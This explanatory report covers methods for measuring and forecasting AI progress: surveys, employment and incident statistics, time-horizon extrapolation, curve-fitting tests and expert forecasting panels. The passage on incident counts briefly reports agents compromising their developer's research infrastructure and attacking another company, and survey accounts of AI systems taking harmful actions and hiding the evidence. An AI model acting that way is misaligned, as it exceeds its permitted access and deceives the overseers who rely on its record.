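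Some surveys ask what people would give up to keep AI. The median respondent in METR's survey said they would give up 29 percent of their salary to keep access for a month. OpenAI asked 101 research staff a similar question about three months of access to AI agents, and the median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its staff. A team willing to lose 40 percent of its members would be valuing the agents at two thirds of the remaining people's work. These choices were hypothetical, so METR proposes taking away some participants' access for a month, which would give them a reason to answer carefully.

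Surveys are more useful when the same people answer them repeatedly. METR's respondents expected AI to make their work 2.5 times as valuable in March 2027. If METR surveys them again that month, it can compare their forecast with the gain they report. A large difference would show that the answers were unreliable, though agreement wouldn't prove that the gain was real. METR also recommends asking managers, who may be better able than workers to judge whether a team produces more.

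### Public statistics

Trials and surveys cover hundreds or thousands of people, whereas official statistics can cover a whole economy. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The question originally covered only AI used to produce goods or services, and the share of firms answering yes rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to roughly 10 percent two years later. In late 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI in any business function, and the share jumped to about 17 percent. The new question counts firms that the old one could miss, such as a bakery that uses a chatbot only for its advertising.

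As with a revised benchmark, the two series can't simply be joined. Dividing the later figures by 1.7 would correct for the jump only if the ratio between the two questions' results stayed the same as AI spread. A statistical office can avoid the problem by asking a random half of the sample the old question and the other half the new one for several rounds.

The share of firms using AI is also a poor measure of how much AI is used. Suppose an economy has 990 firms with five employees each and ten firms with 5,000 each. If only the ten large firms use AI, the adoption rate is 1 percent, although those firms employ 91 percent of all workers. In the Census series, a firm where one person occasionally asks a chatbot for help counts the same as OpenAI. Use also differs greatly within a firm. At OpenAI, a researcher at the 90th percentile used almost ten times as much agent time in October as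 the median researcher, measured by cost.

Employment records come closer to measuring a social effect. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses data from ADP, the largest US payroll company, to compare workers in occupations with different exposure to AI. After late 2022, employment among people aged 22 to 25 fell by 13 percent in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such decline. The study compares jobs within the same firm, which allows for events that affect the whole firm, such as a drop in sales.

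A study that finds falling employment among young people in the jobs most exposed to AI can't rule out every other cause. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and many technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. If they reacted mainly by recruiting fewer junior programmers, young people's employment would have fallen in those same jobs. ChatGPT also appeared in 2022, so the timing doesn't separate the explanations well. It would help to check whether the decline also appears in exposed jobs outside the technology industry, and whether it is larger in firms that adopted AI early than in similar firms that did not.

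AI's effect on employment may be real but not visible in national totals. Suppose young people in the occupations most exposed to AI hold 2 percent of all jobs. A 13 percent fall in their employment would reduce total employment by 0.26 percent, which normal economic changes could easily hide. A labour ministry would therefore notice the effect late if it waited for unemployment to rise, but reacting to every dip in a small group's employment would often mean responding to something other than AI.

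Counts of AI incidents are even harder to interpret. The AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on news reports, recorded 149 incidents in 2023 and 233 in 2024, an increase of 56 percent. More incidents may have happened, or journalists may have paid more attention. If the use of AI doubled over the same period, incidents fell relative to use. The count also gives a minor chatbot error the same weight as a serious attack.

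Many incidents never reach the public. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its own research infrastructure and temporarily shut down part of its training system. If the agents had not also attacked another company, Hugging Face, outsiders might have learned of this only if OpenAI had chosen to tell them. Confidential surveys could reveal some of these unreported incidents. Respondents to METR's survey, for example, described AI systems that had taken harmful actions and tried to hide the evidence.

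A second list also lets researchers estimate how many incidents both lists miss. Suppose a public database contains 200 incidents from one year, a confidential survey finds 120, and 30 appear in both. The database contains 30 of the survey's 120 incidents, or 25 percent. If it contains the same share of all incidents, the total is 200/0.25 = 800. This method assumes that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Serious incidents are probably more likely to appear on both, which would make the estimate too low.

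Coverage can also change from year to year. If the AI Incident Database captured 16 percent of incidents in 2023 and 25 percent in 2024, then about 930 incidents occurred in each year, and the 56 percent increase in recorded incidents came entirely from better reporting.

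## Projecting trends forward

Once a programme has comparable measurements from several dates, forecasters can extrapolate from them. The straight line through two MMLU scores failed because a test score can't exceed 100 percent, so forecasters need a scale on which a simple curve could plausibly continue. They then fit the curve, test it on later data left out of the fit, state how wrong the forecast could be and list what would invalidate it.

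### From a series to a date

Time horizons have no fixed maximum, and on a logarithmic scale steady doubling forms a straight line:

H(t) = H₀ · 2^(t/T)

Here H₀ is the current horizon, T is the doubling time and t is the number of months ahead. Solving for t gives the time needed to reach a horizon H: t = T · log₂(H/H₀).

In METR's November results, the best public models have a time horizon of about 40 hours. A working month of 167 hours is 4.2 times as long, or 2.06 doublings away. Reaching it would take 7.4 months at the latest doubling time of 3.6 months, or 14.4 months at METR's original long-run estimate of seven months. Counting from GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026, that would be April or November 2027. A working year of 2,000 hours is 5.6 doublings away, which would take 20 months at the faster rate and 39.5 at the slower one, so the gap between the two forecasts grows from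 seven months to 19.

An error in today's horizon distorts a forecast less than an error in the doubling time does. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is only 1.2 doublings, which at the faster rate shifts the forecast by about four months, however distant the target. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to abler people, because the long tasks would then be harder than their times suggest. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

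The best test of a doubling time is data that was not used to estimate it. Suppose someone in August 2025 had fitted a line to the horizons of GPT-4 (4 minutes), o1 (40 minutes) and GPT-5 (3 hours). The best fit has a doubling time of 5.5 months and passes within about 0.4 doublings of each point. It predicts 5 hours for February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, and 13 hours for September, when Astra reached about 40. The predictions were too low by 1.2 and 1.7 doublings, several times the line's largest error on the three original points.

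Those misses are a better basis for an interval than the close fit was. If an error of 1.2 doublings is normal about half a year ahead, the trend reaches a working month in 2.06 ± 1.2 doublings, or 3 to 12 months at the faster rate. Two errors in the same direction are too few for a proper interval, but this range reflects the uncertainty better than a single date in April.

The forecast also depends on where the series starts. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025 alone, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days over the longer history. Starting from GPT-5's 3-hour time horizon, these rates give forecasts of roughly 22, 13 and 11 hours for September 2026. All three are below METR's measurement of Astra, although METR used a new task suite, which may account for part of the gap. The 2025 trend came closest, but it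 was based on the fewest models and was the most exposed to chance.

Even the logarithmic scale depends on the assumption that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops this assumption and re-estimates the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose almost steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. In the 21 months between GPT-4 and o1, the horizon went from 4 to 40 minutes, mostly within the range where difficulty hardly rose. In the next 21 months, it went from 40 minutes to about 40 hours. On a scale of difficulty, the recent speed-up would probably look larger than on METR's chart. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues more generally that no available scale of AI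 capability has equal units.

### Epoch's test for acceleration

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up, using four measures: its capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's 50 percent horizon, an index it built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2, the test of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas, t is time and the other letters are numbers estimated from the data.

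| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | a + bt | Progress at a constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning models and others | A possible jump as well as a new rate |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two that meet at a breakpoint | At most one change of rate |
| Log-augmented linear | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | A rate that rises by the same amount each year |
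| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | A rate that multiplies by the same factor each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite capability at the date t₀ |

Because the horizon was already in logarithms, the exponential curve there means that the doubling time itself keeps shrinking.

A curve with more adjustable parameters usually fits the past better, so Epoch AI compared the curves on data not yet used to fit them. For its own index, it fitted every curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured the errors on later models, then added one more observation and repeated the process, a method called expanding-window cross-validation. The main score was the root mean square error over the six months after each cutoff, which gives large errors more weight. Errors of 1, 2 and 4 points, for example, give √((1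 + 4 + 16)/3), or 2.6, while their plain average is 2.3. Epoch AI also prepared each series in four ways, such as keeping only record-setting models or only the companies' main numbered releases, and checked whether leaving out single observations changed which curve scored best.

Fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. That test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code, and companies' recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on such conditions. This may explain why the WeirdML V2 result differs, but the shortage of early WeirdML data may also explain it.

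The winning curve gives reasoning models a separate line, which no forecaster could have known to do in June 2024 because companies had not yet released any. Cross-validation shows that the split describes the later data well, but not that anyone could have predicted the split. Several changes also arrived within a few months of each other, including heavier reinforcement learning and more computation spent on each answer, so the study can't establish which caused the speed-up.

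Several accelerating curves did almost as well as the best curve, so Epoch AI gives no precise growth rate. Suppose one curve rises by 14 points a year and another adds t² points to that, with t in years. After six months they differ by a quarter of a point, which no test could detect. After three years they differ by nine points, which is nearly two doublings of the time horizon at roughly five points per doubling.

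### Forecasting from inputs

Forecasters can also project the inputs to AI development and then estimate the capabilities that will result. The main input is training compute. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, cites a finding by Whitfill and colleagues that compute and time horizons both historically grew three- to fourfold a year. Researchers also improve algorithmic efficiency, which means reaching the same performance with less compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If compute grows 3.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows about tenfold.

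Published estimates of efficiency growth range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year, largely because they measure different things. Some count only better methods for initial training, while others include later training, better data and the use of a stronger model's output. Suppose a company needs 100 units of compute to reach a certain score, and a year later needs only 33 because its methods have improved, a threefold gain. If a rival gets the same score with 1.7 units by training a small model on the answers of the company's large one, the gain is about 60-fold. The 60-fold figure is useful for predicting how soon others will match today's best model, but it is a poor guide to how fast the frontier will move, because nobody can copy answers from a model that doesn't exist yet. Estimates also vary with the benchmark, since training data that resemble one test can raise scores on that test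 much more than they raise general ability.

The choice of efficiency estimate matters most if compute growth slows. On a logarithmic scale, efficiency accounts for 47 percent of the growth in effective compute at the threefold rate and 77 percent at the 60-fold rate. If compute stopped growing and efficiency gains continued at the same pace, a doubling time of 3.6 months would lengthen to 7.7 months at the threefold rate and 4.7 months at the 60-fold rate. Both of these longer doubling times may still be too short, because finding better methods takes experiments, which also need compute.

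A capability index can link effective compute to benchmark results, because one common factor explains much of the variation in scores across benchmarks. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 170 on Epoch's scale and a slope of 0.1 per point. A frontier model at 156 should score σ(−1.4), or 20 percent. If the frontier rises 14 points a year, the expected score is 50 percent after one year, 80 percent after two and 94 percent after three.

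The same approach can predict one measure from another. Before METR had results for Claude Mythos Preview, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* used Anthropic's version of the index to predict horizons of about 40 hours at 50 percent success and 6 hours at 80 percent. The first prediction was hard to check because METR's longest task at the time took 30 hours. Naam gives Mythos an 80 percent horizon of 4 hours, so the second prediction was too high by about 0.6 doublings, or a little over two months of progress. That is a good result for a single model, but an index that leans towards coding will probably predict other coding tests better than work in a law firm.

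OpenAI has suggested a measure that lies between inputs and benchmark results. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that the company published the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A value of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options. Using perplexity avoids having to keep inventing harder tasks, but it leaves out what reinforcement learning adds after the initial training.

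Forecasts based on inputs and forecasts based on past results agree as long as the relationship between inputs and results stays the same. That relationship changed around the start of 2024. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons began to grow about tenfold a year, while compute costs rose no faster than before. Someone who assumed that horizons would keep pace with compute would have predicted about a 12-fold increase over two years, but the new rate gives 100-fold. In future, extrapolating from past results could instead produce forecasts that are too high. The post argues that continuing to scale up compute after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars, and a trend line through past results doesn't account for whether anyone will spend that much.

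### Ceilings, jumps and mixtures

A curve that will later level off can look exactly like an exponential at first. Let E be the horizon under steady doubling and L a ceiling that models can never pass. A simple saturating curve is then

H = L · E/(L + E)

With a ceiling of 1,000 hours, this curve is only 4 percent below the exponential when E is 40 hours. Nobody could detect such a gap in METR's data, where the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Starting from 40 hours now, the saturating curve reaches a working month after 8.2 months instead of 7.4, so the ceiling hardly affects that forecast. But the curve never reaches a working year. A good fit to past data is therefore almost no guide to the longer forecast, which depends on an assumption about L that can't be tested against the data.

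Growth could also become faster than exponential. Todd reports that many people expect this, because a system that can plan and correct its errors over several weeks should be able to do so over several months. A reader replied that a junior developer who completes multiweek tasks isn't necessarily as good as a senior one at guiding a large project for years. If so, longer tasks need additional skills, and progress could slow each time models reach work that requires a new skill.

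METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic shows how hard it is to distinguish a change of rate from a jump. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. On Anthropic's index, growth rose from about 15 points a year to about 29 after October 2025, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). METR estimated the ratio of the new rate to the old at 1.9, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). When METR changed its assumptions about how difficult the tests were, the ratio ranged from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9, according to 凤凰网.

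Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone are consistent with a single step up at Claude Mythos and no later change of rate, but he thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the graph with both a jump and a new slope 1.63 times the old one, and found that this also fitted quite well. The distinction matters for forecasting because a steady 29 points a year and a jump of 14 points followed by 15 points a year both give a gain of 29 points after one year, but gains of 58 and 44 points after two, a gap of nearly three doublings.

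Forecasts also depend on what caused the speed-up. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but according to Infobae it cautioned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the ratio. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Both findings could hold if Anthropic spent the extra money on staff, data and experiments. Anthropic was also catching up with its rivals, while OpenAI was already near the front. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI's own version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's figure of 14 for the whole field since late 2024. That is only about 1.2 times as fast, so Anthropic's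 ratio shouldn't be applied to the whole industry.

A combined series can accelerate even when none of its parts do. Todd found that the combined revenue of the frontier companies he tracked grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Suppose one company starts at 100 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts at 10 and grows tenfold. Their total grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, only because the faster-growing company makes up a growing share of it. Extending that curve would eventually predict growth above tenfold, faster than either company grows. Forecasters should therefore fit the parts separately when the data allow it.

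### How past projections turned out

The UK AI Security Institute first estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. It later revised this to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded the revised trend. An eightfold increase takes two years at the original rate but 14 months at the revised one. A government that had planned its defences around the first estimate would have had ten months less than expected to prepare for that increase, even without counting the newer models.

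Another forecast, from a project called Think Fast, failed faster. The project measured the length of tasks that models can do without writing out their reasoning. From data covering 2019 to April 2026, its median forecast was that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the horizon of Astra, released five months after those data end, at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra had nearly saturated the tasks, but even the low end of its full range, 8 minutes, exceeds the 7 minutes forecast for 2028.

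Some forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. Greenblatt thought horizons could plausibly reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's horizon that month was under three hours. Slowdowns have also not come when expected. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would return to a seven-month doubling time during 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of compute. METR's November results show no sign of this yet at the 50 percent level.

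The best-known projection is AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in 2025. In it, AI systems increasingly automate AI research and set off an "intelligence explosion" in 2027. Early results appeared to lag behind the scenario. In August 2025, commenters on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that GPT-5's 80 percent horizon was 25 minutes, while the scenario's fastest-growing curve reached four hours by the end of the year. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was 75 percent, while the scenario predicted 85 percent by the end of that month.

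Neither comparison was very conclusive. Claude Mythos Preview reached the four-hour mark in early 2026, only a few months late. The coding target was probably impossible to meet honestly, because the faults OpenAI later found imply a maximum score of about 84 percent. The scenario's forecasts for real work have been much less accurate. It predicted that by late 2026 AI would complete software tasks several months long, and Naam calculates that this overestimates the length of real research tasks AI can complete by a factor of more than 100.

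The group behind the scenario has revised its forecasts repeatedly. By April 2026 it had shortened its estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 months (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought a fully automated programmer would need from three years to one, based on his impression of one model. If the horizon doubles steadily every four months, that second change alone brings the forecast date forward by more than six months. By August the group regarded the method as seriously flawed. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that there may be no finite horizon that corresponds to an automated programmer, and began to extrapolate from programmers' productivity gains and from revenue instead.

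METR's report on Anthropic then overturned the August forecast within three months. METR guessed that about 80 percent of the acceleration came from AI. With progress at 1.9 times the old rate, AI would account for a speed-up of 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report that even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance to a speed-up that large by November. They now consider AI-driven acceleration to be five months ahead of the original scenario. All of them expect a superhuman AI researcher, a system good enough that a company would rather rely on it than on the best human researchers, to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, quotes Lifland's previous median as about 2030. They compared several methods:

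| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Extend recent progress in research taste, the skill of choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the degree of automation in Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the extra research speed-up per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

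The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods share much of their data. Several rely on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic reports about itself. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's report (Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026), so outsiders can't check the number that changed the forecast most. The full model is also sensitive to a single extra assumption, and it predicted slower progress when Lifland and colleagues required it to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026. Zvi accepts that progress is accelerating but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, and warns against plans that work only if it arrives that year.

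## Collecting forecasts from experts and forecasters

Extrapolation needs a series of past results, which many important questions lack. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, for instance, covers the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population, and the date when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model. Other questions have a series but depend on what people and institutions decide. At the top 15 technology companies, people with at most a year's experience made up 15 percent of new hires in 2023 and about 7 percent by late 2025. A straight line through those figures reaches zero in 2027, but the median expert in the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* expected the share to stay near 7 percent through 2040.

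### Running a round of forecasts

Dardaman and Gupta (2023), in *Asking Better Questions*, divide forecasting into three steps: define a question with clear criteria for settling it, collect numerical estimates, and check which estimate was best. "Will AI transform science?" fails at the first step because it has no such criteria. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) uses a much more specific question about AGI. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. People could still disagree about whether a system qualifies, so LEAP asks its panelists when more than half of them will agree that AGI exists.

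Forecasts of what a panel will later think are easy to misreport. In its first LEAP results, the Forecasting Research Institute presented 23 percent as the experts' probability for one scenario for 2030, but it had asked what share of panelists would choose that scenario as the best match. An expert who is certain that 23 percent of the panel will choose it gives the same answer as one who sees a 23 percent chance that everyone will. The institute corrected its wording after critics pointed this out, according to comments under its *Introducing LEAP*.

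Organisers also need people from several disciplines, because a computer scientist may know what a model can do but not how quickly hospitals buy software. LEAP includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. It also includes superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. The term comes from a four-year contest run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers picked the most accurate 2 percent of their volunteers, put them in teams and won the contest.

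A single date doesn't show how unsure people are, so organisers ask for several points on a range. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100. If that happens, the median expert put the chance at 25 percent by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Quoting only "2050" leaves out the condition, and the overall chance by then is 40 percent (0.8 × 50 percent). The overall chance reaches 50 percent around 2057, when linear interpolation between the published points gives a conditional chance of 62.5 percent.

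After giving their first answers, participants read each other's reasons and can change their forecasts. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which Hadshar wrote up with the institute, 169 forecasters went through four stages of deliberation over four months. The organisers encouraged persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy, which makes sense for questions about the distant future because the results will come too late to pay forecasters for accuracy. Discussion can improve forecasts. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites trials from Tetlock and Mellers' project in which teams consistently outperformed individuals. But people may also shift towards a confident colleague's answer, so it helps to record each person's forecast before the discussion.

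The organisers then have to combine the answers. Suppose five people put the chance of an event at 2, 5, 10, 20 and 60 percent. The median is 10 percent and the mean is about 19 percent. A third method converts each probability to odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back to a probability, which gives about 12 percent. A ministry that had agreed to act at 15 percent would act on the mean but not on the other two. It should therefore choose the method before it sees the answers.

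*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in the panel's expert forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Publishing only the range of individual best guesses would therefore leave out much of the uncertainty.

### Scoring the answers

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, averaged over all questions:

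Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and N is the number of questions. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. The table compares two invented forecasters.

| Event | Happened? | Cautious forecaster | Squared error | Bold forecaster | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
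| A | Yes | 70% | 0.09 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| B | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 90% | 0.01 |
| C | No | 30% | 0.09 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| D | No | 40% | 0.16 | 80% | 0.64 |
| Average | | | 0.125 | | 0.164 |

The bold forecaster was closer on three of the four events but has the worse score because of one confident mistake. If event D had happened, the bold forecaster would have scored 0.014 and the cautious one 0.175. One event can reverse the ranking when there are only four, so a programme needs dozens of resolved questions before it gives anyone's opinion extra weight.

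Some organisations now publish the Brier Index, a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 100 percent. Guessing 50 percent every time earns 50, and perfect foresight earns 100. Both scores rank forecasters in the same order, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* explains.

### Surveys, panels, trained forecasters and open platforms

The largest one-off surveys come from AI Impacts, a research project that questioned AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) drew 2,778 respondents. LEAP puts new questions to the same panel roughly every month for three years. Trained forecasters answer LEAP's questions and also work for clients through companies such as Good Judgment. Metaculus is a platform where anyone can make forecasts and change them at any time.

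| Instrument | Who answers | How often | Latest median | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | AI researchers | 2016, 2022, 2023 | 2047 | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers |
| AI Impacts | AI researchers | 2016, 2022, 2023 | 2116 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply |
| LEAP experts | Scientists, industry, policy researchers, economists | About monthly | 2050, if before 2100 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists, under the definition above |
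| LEAP superforecasters | People with strong forecasting records | About monthly | 2047, if before 2100 | The same |
| Metaculus | Anyone | Continuously | About 2030, as of early 2026 | A system meets the published thresholds for "weak" or "strong" AGI |

Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus forecasts for such thresholds moved from about 50 years away to about five years from 2025, even when the thresholds include robotics.

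One-off surveys reach many people but go out of date quickly. The journal version of the 2023 survey appeared in October 2025, two years after researchers answered it. In July 2025, AlexChalk (2025) asked in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* whether anyone had a newer equivalent.

A standing panel makes changes of opinion easier to interpret because the same people can be asked again. When two surveys use different samples, part of any change may come from who replied. LEAP's organisers asked their panel in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

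Getting forecasts from superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. An open forecasting platform is free and always up to date, but its users choose which questions to answer, and few may be interested in the one a ministry needs answered.

### How wording moves the answers

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues (2025) report the two AI Impacts medians in the table, which are 69 years apart. The question about tasks included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption" (quoted in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*). The question about labour also concerned what machines could do, since an occupation counted as fully automatable once "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers" (quoted in VentureBeat's *Survey says there's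 a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*).

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Read literally, the two questions shouldn't produce a later date for occupations than for tasks. Respondents may have considered slow adoption anyway, or pictured simpler work when asked about "tasks" than when asked about "occupations". According to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts put the two questions to different people, so no respondent had to reconcile the answers.

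Sarma and colleagues report that framing can shift the median forecast by 10 to 15 years even within a single definition. Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, the median for machines outdoing people at every task moved 13 years closer, from 2060 to 2047. A reworded question could have produced or hidden a change of that size, but AI Impacts kept its questions nearly identical, so wording is an unlikely explanation.

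The table also lists 2047 twice, but for different milestones. AI Impacts' definition includes physical work and requires the machine to be cheaper than a person, while LEAP's excludes physical work and allows the machine to cost up to five times as much as a person. The institute's own summary is inconsistent, because a footnote describes the target as beating "top human performance", which is harder than beating the 90th percentile.

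Better definitions would not remove all the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues note that people who have similar training, work in the same organisation and see the same data often reach very different conclusions.

### How accurate the forecasts have been

In late 2025, the median LEAP expert predicted that the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published these forecasts, GPT-5.2 had already scored 33 percent. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

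The forecast was clearly wrong, but it is less clear what the error shows about AI. The set had only 15 problems, so a score of 33 percent means five correct answers, and each problem is worth almost seven percentage points. The 95 percent Wilson interval for five out of 15 runs from about 15 to 58 percent. According to a note below the institute's post, the four best earlier models had solved only one problem each but three different problems together, so GPT-5.2's five correct answers were a smaller advance for the field than the individual scores suggest.

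A forecast about METR's time horizons doesn't rely on a tiny question set, and progress was again faster than forecasters expected. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panelists predicted the longest 80 percent time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours, which exceeded the public's median and nearly matched the other two with more than seven months left in the year.

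The median expert forecast growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours, or 1.18 doublings, in the 8.4 months between the survey's opening and the end of the year. That is one doubling every 7.1 months, almost exactly METR's original long-run estimate. More recent data suggested a doubling time of about four months, which would have given 6.4 hours. The median expert seems to have used the longer history or expected a slowdown, but the faster recent trend was the better guide.

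*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, also from the Forecasting Research Institute, reviews the institute's 2022 tournament. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall on the 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so a programme has little reason to rely on only one of the groups. Both groups underestimated progress on the AI benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY.

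Forecasters' errors on different AI milestones are not independent, so repeated misses in one direction are weaker evidence of bad forecasting than they seem. Suppose forecasters give a 10 percent chance to each of ten AI milestones and all ten happen. If the milestones were unrelated, the chance of this would be one in ten billion. If all ten depended only on the general pace of AI, it would be one in ten. Some experts told Astral Codex Ten that the misses since 2022 may amount to one large correlated error. Others suspect that superforecasters' usual method, which is to start from how often similar things have happened and adjust slightly, does badly in a field that changes this fast.

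The misses have continued. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics, within the year. Astral Codex Ten counts this forecast among their failures. Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey had expected AI to take 27 years to solve a problem of that kind. One correlated error can explain a run of misses over a short period, but that explanation becomes less convincing if forecasters keep updating and still underestimate progress each time.

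### From short questions to long ones

Nearly all the evidence on forecasting skill comes from questions that resolve within about a year. Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. At least some of their advantage therefore lasts as the horizon lengthens. Astral Codex Ten also points to one encouraging study of 25-year forecasts. Some of the habits Tetlock recommends, such as splitting a hard problem into parts and looking for one's own mistakes, should help at any horizon.

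But accuracy over 300 days may not carry over to forecasts for 2050. Forecasters improve through feedback, which they can't get on questions about 2050 during their careers. They can also do well on questions about next year by assuming that little will change, while a forecast for 2050 depends largely on whether something does. The tournament's 38 resolved questions can't settle whether accuracy carries over, because they test only each person's near-term views.

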